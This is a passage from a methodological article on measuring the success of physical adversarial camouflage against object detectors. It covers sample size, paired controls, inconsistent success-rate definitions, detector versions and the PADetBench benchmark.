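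Images from the same session are rarely independent. Two photographs taken a step apart show almost the same panels under the same light, so if the detector misses the car in one, it will probably miss it in the other. In videos of people, pose also affects detection. The thermal coat's ASR was 81.06% when volunteers stood with their arms hanging and 60.79% when they crossed them. Consecutive frames usually show the same pose, so the second adds little information.

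Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same precision. For groups of $m$ images each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. It is 0 if images from the same group are no more alike than images from different groups, and 1 if every image in a group gives the same result.

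Lyu and colleagues don't report how their 150 images of the Audi were related. Suppose, for illustration, that the images came in 10 groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The effective sample size would be $150 / (1 + 14 \times 0.5) = 18.75$, and the margin would widen from 8 points to about 23. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 72%. With so few groups, a stricter calculation would replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, giving a margin of 26 points.

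Taking more images within the same groups would hardly help. With 1,500 images in each group instead of 15, the effective sample size would rise only from 18.75 to 20. Spreading the original 150 images over 30 groups of five would raise the effective sample size to 50 and narrow the margin of error to 14 points.

The same assumption affects the comparison between textures. BEVCA's ASR against BEVFormer-base was 19.6 points higher than CNCA's. If the photographs of the two textures were unrelated and each set had an effective size of 19, the margin of error on that difference would be 31 points, so chance could explain BEVCA's lead. BEVCA also did better against the other three detectors, but this isn't independent confirmation because all four detectors processed images of the same two wraps.

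Some differences are too small to interpret even if every image is independent. The thermal coat's ASR was 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors, which the paper presents as a sign that outdoor attacks are harder. Each figure comes from about 1,000 images. Even if all of them are independent, the margin of error on the 3.26-point difference is 3.6 points.

Scoring whole clips avoids counting neighbouring frames as separate tests, but gives fewer results. Zhou and colleagues filmed 200 physical clips, but each version of their outfit may have been tested on only about 48, because the non-detection rates for the full outfit and its three reduced versions (39.6%, 12.5%, 4.2% and 2.1%) all match a whole number of clips out of 48. The margin of error for the full outfit would then be 14 points, compared with about 7 if it had been tested on all 200 clips. Clips of the same person may also resemble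 each other, which would widen the margin further.

Small samples make selective publication more misleading. Suppose three teams each test a texture with a true success rate of 50%, using an effective sample of 19, and only the best result gets published. The published rate would average about 60%, even if every team measured and reported its result honestly.

### What one car can reveal

The images in a test can differ because of the camera's view, the place, the day, the print, or the wearer or car. If these sources act independently and the tester repeats each one separately, the uncertainty of the average result is roughly

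$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{n_{\text{objects}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{print}}}{n_{\text{prints}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{place}}}{n_{\text{places}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{day}}}{n_{\text{days}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}}{n_{\text{frames}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance in results due to one source, and "object" means a wearer or a car. Taking more photographs shrinks only the last term.

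| Source of variation | How to measure it | Can a test of one car in one wrap do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Take many views in one session | Yes |
| Places | Move the car to several places | Yes |
| Days | Return to the same places on several days | Yes |
| Prints | Print and fit the same texture again | No |
| Wearers or cars | Repeat the test on other people or cars | No |

If a team tests in a new place each day, it can't tell whether the place or the day caused a difference in results. Testing in the same three places on each of three days would separate the two effects, but would take nine sessions.

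A second wrap of the same texture on the same car would show how much the result depends on the printer and the fitter. Neither full-size study of 2026 reports doing this. If the fitter misaligned the wrap on one door, the error would affect every photograph of that door, and more photographs would not show how a better fit would have performed.

A test with two wearers gives only a very rough estimate of how much results vary between people, and averaging the two results hides any difference between them. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the joint clothes had an ASR of 64.84% against the adversarially trained detector, which is 83 frames out of 128. If each actor supplied 64 frames, the clothes could have worked about equally well on both, or in every frame of one actor and only 30% of the other's.

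### What small tests can show

A test on one car is enough to show that an adversarial texture can still fool a detector after printing and in sunlight, provided the detector reliably finds the plain car but repeatedly misses it from the same positions with the texture on. As with a scale model, the success rate isn't an estimate for cars in general.

Paired controls make a small test more informative. If the same person stands at the same spot in ordinary and adversarial clothes, much of the effect of the place and the wearer's body cancels out. When results in the two sets of clothes have equal variance and correlation $r$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1 - r$. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 40 unpaired observations in each set of clothes.

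Even six paired comparisons can be convincing. Suppose a team films six people, each at a different place, in both ordinary and adversarial clothes, and the detector finds all of them in the ordinary clothes and none in the adversarial ones. If the clothes made no difference, each of the six differences would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance of all six going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. The team should vary which clothes people wear first, because the light may change steadily during a session.

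In the thermal study's outdoor tests, YOLOv9 missed 76.85% of people in the adversarial coat, compared with 23.03% in a random-pattern coat and 8.38% in ordinary clothes. The 54-point difference between the two patterned coats is too large to dismiss, even with so few wearers. If all eight volunteers took part outdoors and each counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be roughly 41 points.

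Zhu and colleagues also tested ordinary clothes and a random pattern as controls. Detectors missed 9.4% to 19.6% of people in ordinary clothes, compared with at most 0.4% in simulation, so ordinary misses account for part of the adversarial outfits' miss rate of 61.2% to 79.2%. The detectors missed people in the random pattern about as often as people in ordinary clothes, which suggests that the rest of the effect came from the computed design.

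Both papers combine their volunteers' results into overall percentages. Reporting each volunteer's results separately would show whether the clothes worked on all of them, and would require no extra filming.

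## Why can success rates from different papers not be set side by side?

Suppose a team photographs a car from 100 viewpoints, first in ordinary paint and then in an adversarial texture. A detector finds the plain car from 90 viewpoints and the camouflaged car from 60. From 55 viewpoints, it finds the car both times.

| | Camouflaged car found | Camouflaged car missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car found | 55 | 35 |
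| Plain car missed | 5 | 5 |

A paper could use these four counts to report a success of 40%, 38.9%, 33.3% or 30 percentage points. All four calculations appear in published studies.

### Four results from one set of photographs

- The share of missed frames is 40 / 100 = 40%. Yan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) of their clothing this way.
- The share of clean detections lost is 35 / 90 = 38.9%. This is the ASR that Lyu and colleagues report for the Audi.
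- The relative loss of recall is 1 − 60 / 90 = 33.3%. Lian and colleagues use the general form $1 - M_{\text{attack}}/M_{\text{clean}}$, where $M$ can be recall or average precision (AP).
- The miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, or by 30 points. Di and colleagues compare the plain and camouflaged Peugeot in this way.

If the detector found the plain car in every view, all four calculations would give the same number. The results differ more as the detector misses the plain car more often. The first calculation doesn't take the plain car into account, so it also counts misses that the camouflage didn't cause.

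The first two results also can't fall below zero, so they can't show when a texture makes a car easier to find. SSD missed the camouflaged Peugeot slightly less often than the plain one. The attack's success would be 12.7% if measured by the share of missed frames, but −1.6% if measured by the relative loss of recall.

A reader who knows the recall for the plain car, $r_0$, and for the camouflaged car, $r_1$, can work out three of the four results. The share of clean detections lost also depends on which views the detector missed. If the texture lowered recall, that share must lie between two limits:

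$$1 - \frac{r_1}{r_0} \;\le\; \text{share lost} \;\le\; \frac{\min(r_0,\ 1 - r_1)}{r_0}$$

If a detector's recall on the same set of views is 0.9 without the camouflage and 0.6 with it, the camouflage hides the target in between 33.3% and 44.4% of the views where it was originally detected. Only a paper that compares the detections view by view can give the exact figure, such as 38.9%.

Even the same formula can give different success rates, depending on which metric is used. With the Peugeot figures for YOLOv5, the formula of Lian and colleagues gives 4.8% if $M$ is AP50 and 13.7% if $M$ is recall.

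### What counts as a miss

The counts in the example depend on rules the tester sets beforehand. Five clothing studies used four different combinations of confidence threshold and IoU cut-off.

| Clothing | Confidence threshold | IoU cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | Average over nine thresholds, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| AdvCaT | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Joint clothes against defended detectors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
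| Outfit with hat, scored over whole clips | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| VFACamou, main comparison | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If a detector draws a well-placed box around a person with a confidence of 0.4, the frame counts as a successful attack under AdvCaT's criterion but as a failure under the one used for the outfit with the hat. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.3 counts as a success for the joint clothes and a failure for AdvCaT.

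In simulated tests by Yan and colleagues, AdvTexture's ASR also depended on the IoU cut-off. Against Faster R-CNN, it rose from 8.12% with a cut-off of 0.01 to 62.20% with 0.5, while the ASR of their own texture stayed at about 93%. Against YOLOv8, AdvTexture's ASR hardly changed, staying between 26% and 29%. Converting results from one cut-off to another would therefore require a different correction for every pair of texture and detector.

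The same results suggest that ASR varies between runs. On a fixed set of images, raising the IoU cut-off can only turn detections into misses, so the ASR can't fall. Yet against YOLOv8, the ASR of the team's own texture fell from 68.76% to 66.84% when the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The team probably drew new poses or viewpoints for each run. If so, differences of up to about two points in this comparison can come from the choice of images alone.

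Papers also differ in how they treat wrong labels. Yan and colleagues count an evasion as successful if the detector either finds nothing near the person or labels the person as something else. Suryanto and colleagues designed ACTIVE to lower the score for every class, because a texture that only suppresses the label "car" may leave a box labelled "truck". But in their AP for cars, a car labelled "truck" and a car that isn't detected at all both count as misses.

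In the example of 100 views, suppose the detector labels the camouflaged car a truck in 12 of the 40 views counted as misses. The share of missed frames is still 40% for someone counting cars at a toll gate, but it falls to 28% for a driving system that must avoid any large obstacle.

### One name, several detectors

A detector's name usually refers to a family of models, so two papers could both accurately say they tested Faster R-CNN and have used different versions. In simulated tests by Lian and colleagues, the ACTIVE texture lowered the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 77.2% to 14.1% when the detector used a standard ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features). With a newer backbone, Res2Net-101, and a longer training schedule, AP50 fell only from 87.4% to 49.4%. By the team's formula, the ASR is 81.7% for the first version and 43.5% for the second.

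Detectors that perform equally well on plain cars can differ widely in how well they resist an adversarial texture. VarifocalNet and RTMDet had almost the same AP50 on plain cars in these tests, 87.4% and 87.5%. With the ACTIVE texture, VarifocalNet dropped to 20.5% and RTMDet to 62.5%. An ASR averaged over several black-box detectors therefore depends heavily on which detectors the team picked.

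Success rates also depend on the detector's training data. The tests of BEVCA showed that briefly training a detector on simulated scenes can double its AP on the plain car and make a rival texture look much weaker.

### Average precision in a small test

AP can jump in a small test because a single false box affects the precision at every rank below it. Suppose a detector finds all the cars in ten photographs, each with a confidence of 0.9, and also draws a box labelled "car" on a garden shed, with a confidence of 0.85. The false box ranks last, so AP is 1. A texture then lowers the confidence for every car to 0.8. The shed now ranks first, and the precision at the $k$-th correct box is $k/(k+1)$. Without interpolation, AP becomes

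$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{k}{k+1} \approx 0.80$$

Suppose a test contains ten cars, and the detector mistakes a shed for a car and scores it above all ten. Average precision (AP) drops by 20 points, from 1.00 to 0.80, although the detector still finds every car at any ordinary threshold. The common form of interpolation, which replaces each precision with the highest one at the same or greater recall, gives 0.91. In a test with 1,000 cars and the same single shed, AP would drop by less than one point with either method.

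The measure can also change within a paper. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports the drop in AP50 for its edited photographs, using test sets of 400 and 728 images. For the camouflage projected onto model cars, it reports detection confidence and success rates instead. Those are easier to interpret for a handful of photographs, but readers can't tell from them how much of the drop in AP50 remained after projection.

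### A second run with the plain car

Even without an adversarial texture, a detector can find a car in one photograph and miss it in the next, because a cloud, a reflection or a small camera movement pushes the confidence score below the threshold. If a team has only one run without the texture, it counts such misses as successes for the texture.

In five views, the detector found only the camouflaged car. The texture is unlikely to have made the car easier to detect, so these results were probably due to chance. If so, chance must also account for some of the 35 views in which the detector found only the plain car.

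To measure flicker, the team can remove the texture and photograph the plain car from the same viewpoints again. Suppose the detector finds the car in 90 views in the first clean run and misses it in 8 of those views in the second. By the definition used for the Audi, ordinary paint then has an ASR of 8 / 90 = 8.9%. If flicker and the texture cause misses independently, the texture's own share $s$ follows from

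$$1 - 0.389 = (1 - 0.089)(1 - s)$$

which gives $s$ = 32.9% instead of 38.9%. The relative loss of recall, at 33.3%, was already close to this, because it subtracts the views gained by chance from the views lost.

A second clean run takes little effort with clothing. With a car, the easiest way is to photograph the plain car twice before fitting the film. That would capture the flicker but not any slower change between the first and last day of the test.

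### A pattern that nobody optimised

Without a random or ordinary pattern as a second control, any unusual paint may look adversarial. In the simulation by Suryanto and colleagues, the random texture lowered YOLOv3's AP by about 20 points and had a larger effect on some other detectors. The table gives AP@0.5 in per cent. The first two rows come from the test on the Audi e-tron and the last two from the test on five other cars.

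| Detector | Plain | Random texture | ACTIVE | Random drop as a share of ACTIVE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.67 | 70.01 | 19.52 | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.30 | 69.09 | 45.08 | 51% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 41.55 | 14% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 14.69 | 52% |

For two of the four detectors, about half of ACTIVE's apparent effect was available without any optimisation. For YOLOv7, very little of it was.

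The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In the same simulation, FCA's relative effect on YOLOv3's AP was 15.2% measured against the plain car but −9.9% measured against the random texture, meaning FCA was less effective than the random texture.

One random pattern isn't an adequate control, because unoptimised patterns differ in how much they affect a model. Suryanto and colleagues also tested their textures on segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. One of these models labelled 90.70% of the plain car's pixels correctly, 78.20% with the random texture and only 50.23% with an ordinary camouflage pattern. The adversarial effect would therefore appear much larger with the random texture as the control than with the camouflage.

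The fairest control would match the computed texture in colour and size of detail. A team could make such controls by shuffling blocks of the texture and printing several shuffled versions on the same film or cloth.

### How well do teams reproduce their rivals' textures?

Most comparisons between textures come from papers that introduce a new one. To compare it with an existing texture, researchers either use the published file or recompute the texture for their own test, and both options can put the existing texture at a disadvantage.

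Lyu and colleagues put five published camouflages on the simulated Audi, using the official files without optimising them again. All five were designed to fool detectors that draw 2D boxes on single images. The result shows that a texture computed against a bird's-eye-view detector beats textures computed against 2D detectors. It can't show how much of the advantage comes from the new method, because the older textures were not computed against the same detector.

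Recomputing a rival method's texture gives it the right target, but its performance then depends on how skilfully a competing team does the work. Suryanto and colleagues rebuilt CAMOU, DTA and ER against YOLOv3 on the same car to compare them with their own method, ACTIVE. They gave all three a resolution of 16 by 16 pixels, which they describe as the best original setting, and changed two of ER's parameters to reach it. ACTIVE's base texture had 64 by 64 pixels. For UPC, they ran the official code and placed the resulting patches on the bonnet, doors, roof and back. They left UPC out of their main comparison because it was designed to attack Faster R-CNN, but still tested it against six other detectors.

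The results sometimes show that a reproduction went wrong. Yan and colleagues optimised each rival clothing design twice, once for Faster R-CNN and once for YOLOv8. A design should normally work best against the detector it was optimised for. Yet for three of the four rivals, the version optimised for Faster R-CNN worked better against YOLOv8 than the version optimised for YOLOv8.

| Design | ASR on YOLOv8, made against Faster R-CNN (%) | ASR on YOLOv8, made against YOLOv8 (%) |
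|---|---|---|
| AdvYOLO | 47.78 | 28.38 |
| AdvTexture | 39.42 | 26.58 |
| AdvCamou | 15.80 | 11.36 |
| UV-Attack | 36.96 | 58.36 |
| VFACamou (the team's own) | 66.10 | 66.86 |

Optimising the first three designs against YOLOv8 apparently achieved little, and some of their recorded successes may be people whom YOLOv8 would have missed in any clothes. The team also tiled the patch designs over the whole garment, which it described as a fairness measure. Tiling gives a patch more area but can destroy the arrangement that made it work, as the tests of tiled patches on clothing showed.

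A better check is to first reproduce a competing method's published score under its original test conditions. If the score matches, a lower score in the new test must come from the new conditions.

### PADetBench

Lian and colleagues built PADetBench to remove most of these differences. It puts published textures into one simulator, CARLA, and runs the same detectors on the same views of each texture. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, of which 25 find and classify objects in one step, 15 first propose regions and then classify them, and 8 use transformers.

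For each attack, the main test has 7,200 images, which combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three places:

$$3 \times 10 \times 2 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 7{,}200$$

The plain object and a version covered in random noise appear in the same 7,200 scenes, so both serve as matched controls. Each evaluation runs one detector on one set of images. The team made 24 main sets for cars and people (20 with attacks, two with plain objects and two with random noise). It ran all 48 detectors on each set under the full conditions and again in six smaller tests that each varied particular conditions. Four traffic-sign sets bring the total to 8,256 evaluations.

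For vehicles, the attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%. ACTIVE was the strongest, with an attack success rate above 70% against some detectors, while other attacks never exceeded 20%. Most attacks had little effect on newer detectors such as RTMDet and recent YOLO versions.

How much more an attack lowers detection than random noise does depends on the detector. With ATSS, a one-step detector, noise lowered AP50 from 83.0% to 47.7%, and ACTIVE, the strongest vehicle attack in the benchmark, lowered it to 23.1%. With YOLOv5, noise lowered AP50 from 88.6% to 76.0%, and ACTIVE lowered it to 74.4%, only 1.6 points below noise.

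The attacks did much worse for people. Average recall fell by less than 20%, and most attacks had an ASR below 20%. Some ASRs were negative, meaning that detectors found people more often in the adversarial pattern. AdvTexture did best, with a median ASR of only 7% over the 48 detectors. AdvCaT's median was zero, although its ASR was 85.94% in its designers' physical test against the detector they had targeted.

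Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks on people do worse because most are flat patches, whereas vehicle textures account for the object's shape. A small test supports part of this explanation. Covering all of the clothing with AdvTexture lowered CornerNet's recall from 87% to 74%, but covering only part of it lowered recall to 81%. Random noise had no effect on that detector.

The choice of attacks may explain some of the rest. AdvPattern is meant to confuse systems that recognise the same person in different cameras, and MTD is meant to confuse object trackers. Two of the vehicle attacks target depth estimation. Low scores for these designs are weak evidence of how well they work for their original purpose.

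The benchmark also shows how strongly test conditions affect a published score. After removing bad weather, night scenes and distant views, the team reproduced the ACTIVE paper's scores for three detectors to within two points. For example, YOLOv7's AP for the ACTIVE car was 41%, compared with the published 42%. Under the benchmark's full conditions, its AP50 for the ACTIVE car was 76.2%. Its score for the plain car barely differed, at 93% in the easier conditions and 90.6% in the full range. The texture therefore lowered YOLOv7's score by about 52 points in the easier conditions and 14 in the full range.

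### A fair comparison that stays indoors

PADetBench can compare attacks fairly, but it does not show how well any of them would work outdoors. Its simulator leaves out the losses from printing, fitting and photographing a texture, so a texture may score well because of properties that would be lost in printing.

Lian and colleagues argue that outdoor tests can't provide matched conditions, and they are largely right, since nobody can photograph 23 attacks in exactly the same light and weather. But their list of limitations mentions only other vision tasks, such as depth estimation, and not the lack of an outdoor check. To show that the simulator is realistic, they invite readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set in which all the pictures are simulated. This tests whether the images convince people, but a detector may respond to differences that people don't notice.

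Comparisons inside the simulator are not entirely fair either. The team had to transfer clothing patterns to CARLA's own pedestrians, which could weaken a pattern that depends on its exact place on the body. The recall figures are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the "50" in its measures as a confidence threshold, which is unusual. If the software counted boxes with very low confidence, a texture that lowered every score from 0.9 to 0.2 could appear to have failed completely.

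### What a paper would have to report

Most of the differences in definition would disappear if teams published one line of data for each photograph of the plain, random and adversarial versions, instead of a single rate. Each line would list the viewpoint and the label, confidence and IoU of every box the detector drew, including low-confidence boxes. Readers could then apply any threshold, decide whether "truck" counts as a success, and calculate all four rates.

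Some facts would still have to come from the paper itself:

- the exact detector weights, the data used to train them, the size of the input image and the software version
- the method of calculating AP, including interpolation and any confidence cut-off applied beforehand
- the result of a second clean run, and how much time passed between runs
- the design of the random or ordinary pattern, with a statement that it used the same material and printer
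- the distance, camera height, direction and light for each group of images, with separate results for each
- the number of wearers or cars, prints, places and days
- for each rival texture, the source of the file, the detector and object its designers intended it for, any changes made to it, and its score under its original conditions

For the 100 views in the example, the data would fill 200 lines, or 400 with a second clean run and a random pattern.
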